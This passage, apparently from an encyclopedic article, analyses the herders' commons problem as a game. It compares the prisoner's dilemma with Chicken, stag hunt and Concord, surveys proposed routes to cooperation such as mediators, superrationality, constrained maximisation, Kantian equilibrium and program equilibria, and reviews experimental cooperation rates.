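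Runge thought this second case much more plausible, since the harm on a pasture of limited size should depend on how many cattle are there. That seems right. But Runge also treated separability and dominance as logically equivalent, and concluded that there can be no dominant strategy without separability. When there are only two choices, separability is sufficient for dominance but not necessary. If harm is separable, the choice that is better in one column is also better in the other. If harm is not separable, heavy use can still be dominant, as the gains of 2 and 1 show. It stops being dominant only if the neighbour's choice turns the gain from heavy use into a loss.

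An equilibrium can also exist when neither user has a dominant strategy. According to Montgomery's *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium*, Davis and Whinston found that separability assures a certain kind of equilibrium in bargaining between firms, and that this equilibrium does not exist without it. A Nash equilibrium does not need separability. The herders who choose freely have one at 1/3 each, even though the harm between them is non-separable.

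If heavy use is no longer dominant, the game that replaces the prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a neighbour's heavy use lowers or raises the gain from extra use. Crowding lowers it, which leads towards Chicken. In a stag hunt, a herder must instead lose from extra use when the neighbour shows restraint and gain from it when the neighbour uses the pasture heavily. The yield model does not produce this combination for any value of H above 1/4.

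Nor do the grazing costs in Runge's own example. In a simple version, a herder with q₁ cattle whose neighbour has q₂ faces a cost of

Aq₁² + Bq₁q₂,

where A and B are positive constants. Each animal the neighbour adds raises the cost of every animal the herder owns, so the herder wants fewer cattle as the neighbour keeps more. A herder with these costs would respond to the neighbour's restraint by grazing *more*. Runge used such costs to argue against dominance and then turned to the assurance game, another name for the stag hunt, in which a herder responds to restraint with restraint.

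With some resources, each user does best by matching the other's choice. Suppose the herders' pasture has a slow-growing grass that returns only if both graze lightly, adding 15 to each herder's payoff. R rises from 50 to 65 and the other payoffs stay the same. A herder whose neighbour holds back now gets 65 from light use and 60 from heavy use, but a herder whose neighbour grazes heavily still does better by grazing heavily, with 30 rather than 20. Mutual restraint and mutual overuse are therefore both equilibria. Light use has the higher expected payoff for a herder who is more than two thirds sure that the other will hold back, so doubt about the other herder can cause overuse.

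### How small changes turn one game into another

Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, maps such changes by ranking each player's four payoffs from worst to best. Swapping the best and second-best payoffs turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Swapping the worst and second-worst turns it into Chicken. Making both swaps produces a game that Bruns calls Concord, in which restraint is dominant and the players have no dilemma. In the herders' table, the swaps could come about like this:

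| What happens on the pasture | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original table | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The grass collapses if both overuse it | 60 | 50 | 15 | 20 | Chicken |
| A valuable grass returns if both hold back | 60 | 65 | 30 | 20 | Stag hunt |
| Both of these changes | 60 | 65 | 15 | 20 | Concord |

In the yield model, the same two swaps occur one after the other as H rises. S overtakes P at H = 3/8, which makes the game Chicken, and R overtakes T at H = 1/2, which makes it Concord.

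Bruns similarly matches the games to real resources. A prisoner's dilemma fits if an overgrazed pasture still yields grass and each user gets more from it than they would by limiting their own livestock. Chicken may fit better if mutual overuse would leave a fishery without profits or a pasture too degraded to graze. A stag hunt may fit if users can control access and careful grazing is much more productive. The severity of the damage also matters in climate negotiations. DeCanio and Fremstad, whose work Bruns builds on, found that which game countries are playing depends mainly on the assessed size of the global risk.

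The change can also affect only one player. Suppose Herder 2's end of the pasture is poorer, so that mutual overuse would leave Herder 2 with 15 while Herder 1 still got 30. Heavy use remains dominant for Herder 1, so Herder 2 gets 15 from heavy use or 20 from light use, and chooses light use. Herder 1 then gets 60 and has no reason to change the arrangement, which is why Bruns warns that users may get stuck partway between two games.

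### The dispute over the herders' problem

Runge argued against the prisoner's dilemma model by first pointing to the many communities that have kept stable rules for shared land. If breaking the rules were always in each user's interest, such rules should collapse unless an outside authority enforced them. That enforcement would be expensive, and someone would have to stop the enforcers from neglecting their own duties. Runge also argued that the standard account confuses *open access*, where nobody has defined rights of use, with *common property*, where a definite group of people holds those rights together.

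Runge argued that herders overgraze mainly because they are unsure what the others will do. If so, a rule works by letting them know what to expect from one another, and once they trust it they have no reason to break it. In a later article, *Institutions and the Free Rider*, Runge accepts that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma helps explain how institutions break down, but argues that it cannot explain how or why they develop.

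This account is coherent if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, but the argument that they are is weak. Runge wrote that the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem if we simply drop the assumption that individuals choose independently of what they expect others to do. However, the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma make overuse dominant even without that assumption, so only a change in the payoffs can make restraint the best reply to restraint.

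Runge's own payoffs came from a game about a couple choosing between the ballet and the dog races, who would rather go to either together than go out separately. Runge supposed that both prefer the ballet, and treated the two ways of ending up apart as equally bad. For herders, this would mean that someone who overgrazes alone does no better than the neighbour who holds back, and does worse than if both overgrazed. It is hard to see why a heavy grazer would benefit from the neighbour's extra animals. The slow-growing grass example avoids this oddity, but it depends on a fact about the pasture that someone would have to check.

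In *Institutions Matter* (2010), Daniel Cole and Peter Grossman preferred the assurance game because herders, unlike the prisoners, are free to communicate and make arrangements. They claimed only that herders have far more opportunity than the prisoners to change their expected payoffs by cooperating, not that they will always reach a cooperative solution.

If the objection is that herders can *change* their payoffs, it concerns the rules around the game, which in turn affect the payoffs. Suppose the herders set up a village fund, and anyone who grazes heavily while the other holds back must pay 15 into it. T falls from 60 to 45, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Cole and Grossman are right that a full description of the herders' situation should include the chance to make such arrangements. But this does not refute the argument from the original table, which assumes that no arrangement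 has changed the payoffs. Cole and Grossman would also need to show that herders will set up the fund and that someone will collect the 15.

In the yield model, changing the rules can change what users earn even when the payoff formula stays the same. If one of two herders takes first and the other sees the result, the first takes 1/2 and the second takes 1/4. They earn 1/8 and 1/16, a lower total than when they choose at the same time. Gilles and colleagues find that a different change helps slightly. With eight users, five can form a group that decides its take jointly and moves first. Each member then earns 1/80, compared with 1/81 without the group, and the three outsiders earn 1/64 each. No user would gain by leaving or joining the group. However, this result depends on the five sticking to their joint decision, and people in a prisoner's dilemma would need a reason to do that.

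Carrozzo Magli and colleagues defend the prisoner's dilemma against a 2012 article by Florian Diekert. In Diekert's table, each player gets 1 if everyone keeps one cow. A player who alone adds a second cow gets 2 − ε, where ε is a small loss to every user. If everyone adds one, the pasture is ruined and each player gets 0. A player who holds back while the others add a cow gets 1 − ε, which is better than the 0 from joining them, so the game is Chicken.

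The objection to this table is that it treats "all other players" as a single player. One person's extra cow lowers everyone's payoff by ε, and the extra cows of all the others together also lower it by ε, however many there are. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues instead give each extra cow the same effect. If everyone ends up with 0 when all N players add a cow, each cow must lower every player's payoff by 2/N. Adding a cow then gains its owner 1 − 2/N whatever the others do, so it is the dominant strategy when there are three or more players. With three, the gain is 1/3.

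This repairs the inconsistency, but it also makes the harm separable, which produces the dominance. In the notation of the herders' table, each extra cow has a benefit b of 1 and does total damage c of 2, whether it is the first extra cow or the last. With two players, b equals c/2, so an owner neither gains nor loses by adding a cow. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues note that a slightly larger private benefit would restore the prisoner's dilemma. They also accept that the game can be Chicken if the damage is small up to a threshold and the resource suddenly collapses beyond it.

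Their second argument, in an appendix, does not require separable harm. They assume that two cows bring more profit than one if the pasture survives, and that one person's choice hardly affects its chance of survival. Each user then does better with two cows, unless ruin is already certain and both choices bring no profit. This is a good argument for large groups. The yield model gives it some support, because the range of heavy amounts that produce a prisoner's dilemma widens as users join. Heavy use is dominant up to 1.5 times the light amount with two users, 1.9 times with ten, and 1.99 times with a hundred. But the argument does not apply to two herders, because neither has a negligible effect on the pasture.

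The disagreement affects what users need in order to cooperate. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues write that adequate communication is enough if users face a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma it is not enough, and they think users would then need a third party, such as a government, or endless repetition among patient players. Showing that a commons is not a prisoner's dilemma would not justify Runge's optimism, because it might be Chicken, in which two herders who promised each other restraint would each still gain by breaking the promise if the other kept it. Herders need no enforcement only if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt or of Concord.

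### Which game do real users face?

Most of this debate relies on reasoning about what a pasture or fishery is like. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, argues that the prisoner's dilemma does not necessarily describe commons without regulation. It considers Chicken, coordination games, and groups whose members have different kinds of payoffs. Finding out which applies in a particular place requires estimating what its users gain and lose.

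In *A game model of people's participation in forest management in Northern India*, Lise (2005) modelled villagers' decisions about whether to take part in managing the nearby forests they use as a game between one villager and all the others. Lise estimated the game for three cases with different institutions and histories, and found incentives for mutual participation in 23 of the 32 villages.

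That result counts against the idea that users of a commons are always trapped, but it does not mean 23 villages face a stag hunt. Lise tested for incentives by calculating critical discount factors, which measure how much weight people must give to future payoffs for cooperation to be worthwhile. A village with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma could pass that test if its people expected to keep dealing with one another.

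Observing behaviour alone is unlikely to show which game the herders are playing, because the payoffs that distinguish the games often belong to outcomes that nobody sees. A prisoner's dilemma differs from a stag hunt in that T is larger than R. If every herder holds back, an observer can measure R but not T, because there is no lone heavy user, and if every herder overgrazes, the observer can measure only P.

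## Can the players promise or reason their way to restraint?

Suppose two herders know that the herders' table describes their pasture. They will choose only once, and nobody will enforce an agreement between them. Mutual restraint would give each of them 50 instead of 30. Proposals for achieving it range from talking beforehand to letting a computer program choose for them. A proposal fails if a herder would still gain 10 by grazing heavily.

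### Promises and recommendations

Suppose the herders meet the evening before and promise each other restraint. The promise isn't binding and changes none of the payoffs, so breaking it still earns a herder 10, whether or not the other keeps it. Game theorists call such promises *cheap talk*.

The promise also gives the listener no information. Herder 1 gains 30 from Herder 2's restraint whatever Herder 1 plans to do, so a herder who intends to overgraze has as much reason to promise restraint as one who intends to hold back.

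Promises can work without enforcement if the payoffs form a stag hunt, as on the pasture with the slow-growing grass, because a herder who believes the neighbour's promise does best by holding back too. Letting players talk often increases restraint in experiments with cash prizes, but the cash is not the whole payoff for a player who dislikes breaking a promise.

The herders might instead ask a mediator for advice. The mediator picks a pair of choices at random, using probabilities that both herders know, and privately tells each herder which choice to make. The scheme is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept from the game theorist Robert Aumann, if neither herder can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. A herder told "light" does not know what the other was told, but heavy use is better by 10 whichever choice the other makes. Both herders would therefore follow only a scheme that always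 recommends heavy use. Binmore (2007) points out in *Game Theory* that a strictly dominated choice remains dominated whatever the players learn about other matters.

A mediator can help in Chicken. In the yield model with a heavy amount of 0.40, the payoffs are T = 56, R = 50, S = 35 and P = 32, and herders who randomise separately average 40 each. Suppose a mediator recommends light grazing to both herders one time in five, and otherwise recommends heavy grazing to one, chosen at random, and light grazing to the other. When a herder hears "light", the other is twice as likely to have heard "heavy" as "light". The herder then averages 40 whether they obey or not, so they gain nothing by disobeying. A herder who hears "heavy" gets 56 by obeying and 50 by disobeying. Each herder averages 46.4 overall. The scheme works because light use is sometimes a best reply in Chicken, but never in the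 herders' table.

### Moving in turn

If the herders move one after the other, the first can set an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Hume's discussion of this version, in which two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but the farmer who would have to help first expects no help in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

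The herders have the same problem. Heavy use is dominant for Herder 2, who therefore grazes heavily whatever Herder 1 has done. Herder 1 can predict this, and so chooses between a payoff of 20 from light use and 30 from heavy use.

Herder 2 now has four possible plans: always graze lightly, always graze heavily, copy Herder 1, or do the opposite. If Herder 2 plans to copy, Herder 1 gets 50 from light use and 30 from heavy use, so heavy use is no longer dominant for Herder 1, who moves first. But once Herder 1 has grazed lightly, Herder 2 can gain 10 by grazing heavily instead of copying. In the only equilibrium, Herder 1 still grazes heavily and Herder 2 plans to graze heavily whatever Herder 1 does.

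Copying Herder 1's choice would work if Herder 2 could commit to it before Herder 1 moved. Herder 1 would then choose light use, and both would get 50. The commitment has to depend on what Herder 1 does, because if Herder 2 committed to light use regardless, Herder 1 would graze heavily and leave Herder 2 with 20. It also has to be binding, so the penalty for breaking it must be at least the 10 that Herder 2 would gain from heavy use, as it might be under an enforceable contract.

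A herder with this power might not use it to bring about mutual restraint. Suppose Herder 2 commits to graze heavily if Herder 1 does, and to toss a coin if Herder 1 grazes lightly, grazing lightly only on heads. Herder 1 then averages 35 from light use and gets 30 from heavy use, so Herder 1 grazes lightly. Herder 2 averages 55, more than the 50 from simply copying Herder 1's choice.

Nigel Howard studied conditional choices systematically by letting one player respond to the other's plan. Suppose Herder 2 plans to copy Herder 1, and Herder 1 plans to graze lightly only if Herder 2 has that plan. Both then graze lightly and get 50, and neither can gain by changing plans alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why either player should expect the other to carry out such a plan when the other would benefit from ignoring it. Howard's result shows that suitable conditional plans would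 be in equilibrium if the herders could bind themselves to them, but the herders still need a way to do so.

### The argument from symmetry

Another argument for restraint does not depend on either herder influencing the other. Both face the same table, so if both are rational, the same reasoning should lead them to the same choice. They will then get either 50 each or 30 each. Since 50 is more, a rational herder should graze lightly. The philosopher Lawrence Davis presented a version of this argument in 1977.

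In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) compared the reasoning to arithmetic. Two children in distant counties who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. A child who first writes 49 and then corrects it gets a better idea of the other child's answer but does not change it. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they recognise that they are reasoning in the same way and rely on each other to recognise it too.

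Superrational herders could also randomise. If both graze lightly with the same probability p, each averages 30 + 20p, which is highest when p is 1. If T were 90, each would average 30 + 50p − 30p², which is highest when p is 5/6, as in the die-rolling scheme described earlier.

Hofstadter tested the argument on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, which counted in a separate game with each of the other nineteen, for payoffs of T = $5, R = $3, P = $1 and S = $0. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six decided by tossing a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. The argument assumes that all the players reason alike, which was false for this group.

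### How alike do the herders have to be?

A weaker version of the argument needs only some similarity. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) connected the game to a puzzle about prediction that the philosopher Robert Nozick published ten years earlier. A person can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque one. But people who leave the $1,000 usually get the million, while people who take it usually get only the $1,000.

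The herders' table has the same structure. Each herder starts from 20, can add 10 by grazing heavily, and gets another 30 if the other herder holds back. The 10 corresponds to the $1,000, the 30 to the million, and the other herder to the predictor. Lewis argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, and that nobody has to think of it as a prediction. One way to predict a person's choice is to watch what a replica of that person does in the same situation, and another person facing the same choice is a rough replica.

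Suppose Herder 1 expects the two choices to match with probability p, whichever choice Herder 1 makes. Light use then has an expected payoff of

50p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 30p,

and heavy use has an expected payoff of

30p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 30p.

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates a choice by what one should expect to happen given that one makes it, so it recommends light use if p, the probability that the two players' choices match, is above 2/3. Lewis gave the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger, here 10/30. If the probability of a match differs between the two choices, the average of the two probabilities must exceed the threshold.

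The threshold for two herders is b/c, where b is the benefit of heavy use and c is the damage it does. On this pasture that is 40/60, or about 67%. If heavy use did more damage for the same benefit, the herders' choices would not have to match as often. With a hundred herders and the same b and c, each pair's choices would have to match with a probability of about 83%, because a herder's own gain from heavy use is larger in a large group.

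In *causal decision theory*, the value of a choice depends only on what it causes. Neither herder's choice affects the other's, so Herder 1 should assume the same probability of heavy use by Herder 2 when evaluating both options. Heavy use is then better by 10, whatever that probability is. Lewis accepted this view and thought defection rational even if the players were certain to choose alike. The earlier proof that heavy use is better for every value of q also used the same q for both choices. Someone reasoning evidentially would reject that step.

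Even an evidential reasoner may not find the required similarity between strangers. Suppose a herder knows nothing about other people and considers every possible share of light users equally likely. By the rule of succession, a standard result in probability, the chance that the next person will choose as the herder did is exactly 2/3. That only reaches the threshold, so the two options are equally good. A herder who already knew that 70% of people graze heavily would learn nothing about others from his or her own choice. Another person's choice would match heavy use 70% of the time and light use 30% of the time. The average of 50% is below the threshold, so evidential reasoning would also favour heavy use.

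Binmore calls the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins" and considers it a correct analysis of the wrong game. If the herders were certain to make the same choice, the two lopsided outcomes would be impossible, and a single decision would give each herder either 50 or 30, as if there were only one player. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can choose either option while the other's choice stays the same. Two rational herders will choose alike, but the comparison in the table shows that both will choose heavy use.

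This reply is strong against the claim that only matching outcomes are possible, but weaker against Lewis's version, which leaves all four outcomes possible. Binmore answers that players whose choices are correlated at all are not choosing independently, so they are not playing a prisoner's dilemma. But "independently" can mean that neither choice affects the other, or that neither is evidence of the other. Two herders with the same upbringing could choose independently in the first sense but not the second. The table gives only the payoffs, so it is not enough to settle whether causal or evidential reasoning is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both positions still have committed defenders.

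### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier asked which disposition a self-interested person would do best to have. A *straightforward maximiser* always makes the choice with the highest payoff. A *constrained maximiser* grazes lightly with people who will do the same and heavily with everyone else. If the herders can see each other's dispositions, choosing a disposition is a game with these payoffs:

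| | Herder 2: constrained | Herder 2: straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1: constrained** | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |
| **Herder 1: straightforward** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

Being constrained never gives less than being straightforward, and gives 20 more when the other herder is constrained too.

People can usually read each other only imperfectly. Suppose a share m of the population is constrained. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability u, and both graze heavily if they fail to. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for one of their own with probability v, and then grazes lightly beside a heavy user. On the herders' table, a constrained maximiser averages

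30 + 20mu − 10(1 − m)v,

and a straightforward one averages

30 + 30mv.

A player does better by being constrained if u/v is greater than 1 + 1/(2m). If half the population is constrained, constrained players must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. If only a tenth is constrained, they must be more than six times as likely. Gauthier's proposal therefore works best where constrained maximisers are already common.

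Binmore doubts that people can read each other this well, or that they have the willpower to commit themselves in advance. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he adds that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit. Transparency may be more realistic for firms and countries, which may have to deliberate in public before they act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests.

Even with complete transparency, two constrained herders who have recognised each other can each still gain 10 by grazing heavily. Binmore concludes that the argument shows only that choosing the constrained disposition is rational in the game of choosing dispositions, not that cooperating is rational in a prisoner's dilemma. *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* takes the other side. It describes a person who does not maximise as cooperating with the other player, and attributes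 the view that rationality requires maximising to most economists, including Binmore, and some philosophers. On either view, a constrained maximiser gives up 10 that a self-interested player would take. Self-interest might explain why someone would want to become a constrained maximiser, if that were possible.

It might not recommend Gauthier's disposition in particular. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed "reciprocal cooperation", which means holding back only if the other's restraint depends on it. Against a herder who always grazes lightly, a reciprocal cooperator would get 60 and a constrained maximiser 50. Danielson wrote computer programs that approximated both dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reciprocal cooperator did better than the constrained maximiser against a program that always cooperated, and equally well against one that always defected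 and against the two programs themselves.

### Team reasoning and Kantian choice

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of *team reasoning*, in which people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Each member works out which combination of choices is best for the team, then does their part. If the herders judge outcomes by total benefit, the best combination is mutual restraint, which yields a total of 100.

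A herder who thinks this way may have a neighbour who does not. In the herders' table, each switch to light use adds 20 to the total, so a herder concerned only with the total would hold back even beside a heavy user, and get 20. In Sugden's version, members do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others reason as a team too, so a herder would not hold back beside a known heavy user.

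Team reasoners differ from other players in how they reason, as well as in what they care about. A change in payoffs would be enough to produce restraint in the herders' table. If each herder's payoff were the total, light use would be dominant, since 100 is more than 80 and 80 is more than 60. But the theory also applies where everyone already wants the same thing. Suppose two herders each choose between a north and a south pasture, and each gets 50 if they meet in the north, 30 if they meet in the south, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting in either pasture is an equilibrium, so a herder cannot settle on the north by best-reply reasoning alone, but can by team reasoning. Someone who asks only what to do for his or her own payoff will still graze heavily in the herders' table.

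The economist John Roemer has each player consider what would happen if everyone changed their behavior in the same way, rather than if that player changed alone, as in a Nash equilibrium. In a *Kantian equilibrium*, no player wants everyone to make such a change. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. In the herders' table, each herder compares a payoff of 50 from mutual restraint with 30 from mutual overuse, so both choose light use.

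Roemer's idea also restores the best total in the yield model, where a herder's payoff is x(1 − total take). Suppose each herder considers multiplying both takes by the same factor k. If the current total is X, a herder who takes x would then earn

kx(1 − kX).

Each herder's payoff is highest when kX, the total after both takes are multiplied by k, is 1/2. If the total is already 1/2, which gives the largest total benefit, neither herder wants to scale both takes up or down. This is true even if the shares are unequal, such as 3/8 and 1/8. If the herders instead consider *adding* the same amount to both takes, the only equilibrium is 1/4 each, so this version gives the same total but also determines the shares.

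A Kantian herder does badly when paired with a herder who plays a best reply. If the Kantian takes 1/4, the other's best reply is 3/8. On the scale where mutual restraint gives each herder 50, the Kantian gets 37.5 and the other gets 56.25. Two herders who both played best replies would get about 44.4 each, so the Kantian is worse off than in the ordinary equilibrium.

Roemer's theory does not require altruism, since its players can care only about their own consumption. But they must compare only outcomes in which everybody changes together, and a herder on the pasture can change alone. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, recalls a mother's rebuke, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", and the child's silent answer, "I am not everybody; I am just me." That answer refutes the claim that self-interest requires Kantian choice. Some people may still choose in the Kantian way, and they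 would solve the problem without an enforcer if they could count on meeting each other.

### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each player writes a computer program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits the concept to Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004). Related proposals go back to the 1980s.

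The simplest successful program chooses light use if the other program is identical to it and heavy use otherwise. If both herders submit it, each gets 50. A herder who submits a different program against it faces heavy use and gets at most 30. Neither herder can gain by changing programs alone, so this is a *program equilibrium* with mutual restraint.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game. If one herder submits a program that always grazes heavily, the other can do no better than submit the same. Two programs could also enforce an unequal arrangement in which Herder 2 always grazes lightly and Herder 1 does so half the time. Each program would graze heavily against any other program. Herder 1 would average 55 and Herder 2 would average 35. Both prefer this to the 30 they would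 get by submitting something else, so the herders still have to settle on one equilibrium out of many.

Restraint is also fragile if it requires identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs, one in C++ and one in Python, that would defect against each other even if they followed the same rule.

A more robust program, called DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate by choosing light use. Two such programs will both choose light use, which follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs will choose light use. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and choose light use, which would make the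 statement true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. The 2016 paper presented a version of the theorem for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another solution, a program that chooses light use with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The ε stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, because eventually one simulated program chooses light use without simulating further, and every program up the chain copies it. On the herders' table, someone who submitted a program that always grazed heavily would average 30 + 30ε against this one. That is less than the 50 they would get by submitting this program too, as long as ε is below 2/3.

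The simplest program uses similarity, as the twins argument does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) discusses program games alongside Newcomb's problem for this reason. But a causal reasoner can accept the program version, because the other program reads the submitted code, and submitting different code would change what that program does.

Program equilibrium therefore gives self-interested players a reason for restraint, because it lets them make conditional commitments that both can see and neither can withdraw. A herder who could replace the program after the other had read it would gain 10 by doing so. Such commitments may be practical for AI agents whose code other agents can read, an application that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* mentions. Two herders at a pasture would need another way to make their commitments visible and binding.

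### A designed belief

Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, leave the players self-interested and change what they believe. A *conjecture* is a player's belief about how the other's choice varies with his or her own. In the paper's example of a shared resource of size K, a player who takes x while the other takes y has a payoff of

ln(x) + ln(K − x − y).

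This is the logarithm of the payoff in the yield model, with K in place of 1, so the best replies are the same. Each player takes K/3 in the Nash equilibrium and K/4 at the social optimum.

A coordinator now gives each player the conjecture "the other takes whatever I take". A player who believes this chooses x to maximise ln(x) + ln(K − 2x), which gives x = K/4. If both players act on the conjecture, each takes K/4 and sees the other take the predicted amount. Morri and colleagues require this consistency so that players have no reason to change their behaviour after seeing the result.

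The prediction is correct only while both herders act on it. With K = 1, a herder who considers taking 3/8 believes that the other would also take 3/8, which would leave each with 37.5 on the scale where mutual restraint gives 50. But the herders choose at the same time, so the other would still take 1/4, and the larger take would earn 56.25. Each herder holds back because of a false belief about what would happen if they took more, and one who tried a larger herd would discover the mistake.

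The paper also defines a stronger kind of consistency, in which the conjecture must match the slope of the other player's best reply. The conjecture used for the commons would fail this test, because a herder in the yield model does best by taking half a unit *less* for each extra unit the other takes. If both herders believed the other would respond this way, each would take 2/5 of the resource, more than the 1/3 they take in the Nash equilibrium.

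The herders would also have to believe the coordinator, who is an outsider. Morri and colleagues acknowledge that players may not trust or accept conjectures from a central authority, and offer a version in which the coordinator gives each player only a target payoff and the players work out their own conjectures. That reduces the coordinator's role, but a self-interested herder who understood the pasture would still have no reason to adopt a belief that made a profitable choice look unprofitable.

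## What do people do when they play the game once?

In the one-shot game, a herder earns 10 more by grazing heavily. When experimenters offer people the same kind of choice for money, many still hold back. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies found an average cooperation rate of 47.4%, ranging from 5% to 96.9%. In experiments, T, R, P and S are usually sums of money, which may not be the participants' true payoffs.

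### Does the size of the prizes matter?

Someone who cared only about money would defect in every prisoner's dilemma, whatever the gaps between the payoffs. Actual cooperation rates vary with those gaps, but researchers disagree about which gap matters most.

Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. In one-shot games, the risk of cooperating alone, which depends on P − S, best explained the differences in cooperation rates. Temptation, which depends on T − R, mattered more in games with a fixed number of repetitions. Mengel concluded in LSE Business Review that worry about exploitation, more than greed, usually keeps people from cooperating. Mengel's examples include the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. Splitting carries little risk because a finalist whose opponent steals gets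 nothing either way, and finalists split surprisingly often.

*Golden Balls* is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because P equals S, so stealing is not strictly dominant. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that some games in Mengel's data also failed the condition T > R > P > S. When they removed these games, the estimated effect of risk fell by almost half. They then kept only games that also met 2R > T + S, as the herders' table does. In the remaining 36 games, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect, though a sample this small could easily miss one.

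Gächter and colleagues also ran their own experiments. In the main ones, R was always 500 units of experimental currency, and the other three amounts varied across eight games. University of Nottingham students and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, played all eight. They learned no results until the end, when one randomly chosen game determined their pay. Another 1,609 online workers played only one game each. The table gives the share who cooperated:

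| T | P | S | 162 students, all eight games | 160 online workers, all eight games | 1,609 online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
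| 800 | 400 | 40 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Multiplying the herders' table by ten gives T = 600, R = 500, P = 300 and S = 200, which is close to the four games with T = 600. On average, 41% of the students and about 55% of the online workers cooperated in those games. If the herders behaved like the students, both would hold back about one time in six.

People in all three groups cooperated more when the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, was larger. A larger temptation reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, but had no significant effect on those who played only one. People who saw several games in a row may have been more likely to notice how the temptation differed between them. The risk of cooperating alone had no significant effect in any group.

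The effect of R − P is interesting because the argument for dominance does not depend on this gap, but the design does not isolate the effect completely. The experimenters measured risk as a percentage of P, so doubling P also doubled P − S in money. Some participants may have reacted to that larger loss. However, lowering S from 90 to 20 also widened P − S, and it made little difference.

Participants in the eight-game experiment also estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate. Those who gave higher estimates cooperated more often, with a correlation of 0.48 among students and 0.41 among online workers. They may have wanted to return the restraint they expected. Or people who had decided to cooperate may have assumed that others would think as they did, as in the argument from symmetry.

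Communication has a more consistent effect than any of these gaps. According to *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, groups regularly cooperate more when their members can talk. The review cites an experiment in which e-mail worked as well as meeting in person for a simple task, but less well for a complex one.

### Does knowing the other player's choice matter?

Because heavy use is dominant, a herder doesn't need to know what the other has chosen. In their 1992 paper *Thinking through uncertainty*, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested whether people reason this way.

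Students played a series of one-shot games, each supposedly against a different student. They received no feedback, according to *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014). In some games, the experimenters told them the opponent's choice before they made their own. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* describes the cover story, which was that chance had put the participant in a "bonus group" with access to this information. Each game appeared in three versions. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew that the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

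These rates show that many participants did not follow the dominance argument. When participants did not know the other player's choice, they cooperated in 37 cases out of 100. At most 19 of those (3 + 16) could come from people who would also cooperate after learning that the other player had defected, or after learning that the other player had cooperated. In at least 18 cases out of 100, therefore, a participant who cooperated without knowing the other player's choice defected once they knew it, whichever choice it was.

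This violates the *sure-thing principle* of the statistician Leonard Savage. As *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* states it, someone who prefers one option if an event occurs, and also if it does not, should prefer that option without knowing whether the event will occur. Psychologists call the violation the *disjunction effect*.

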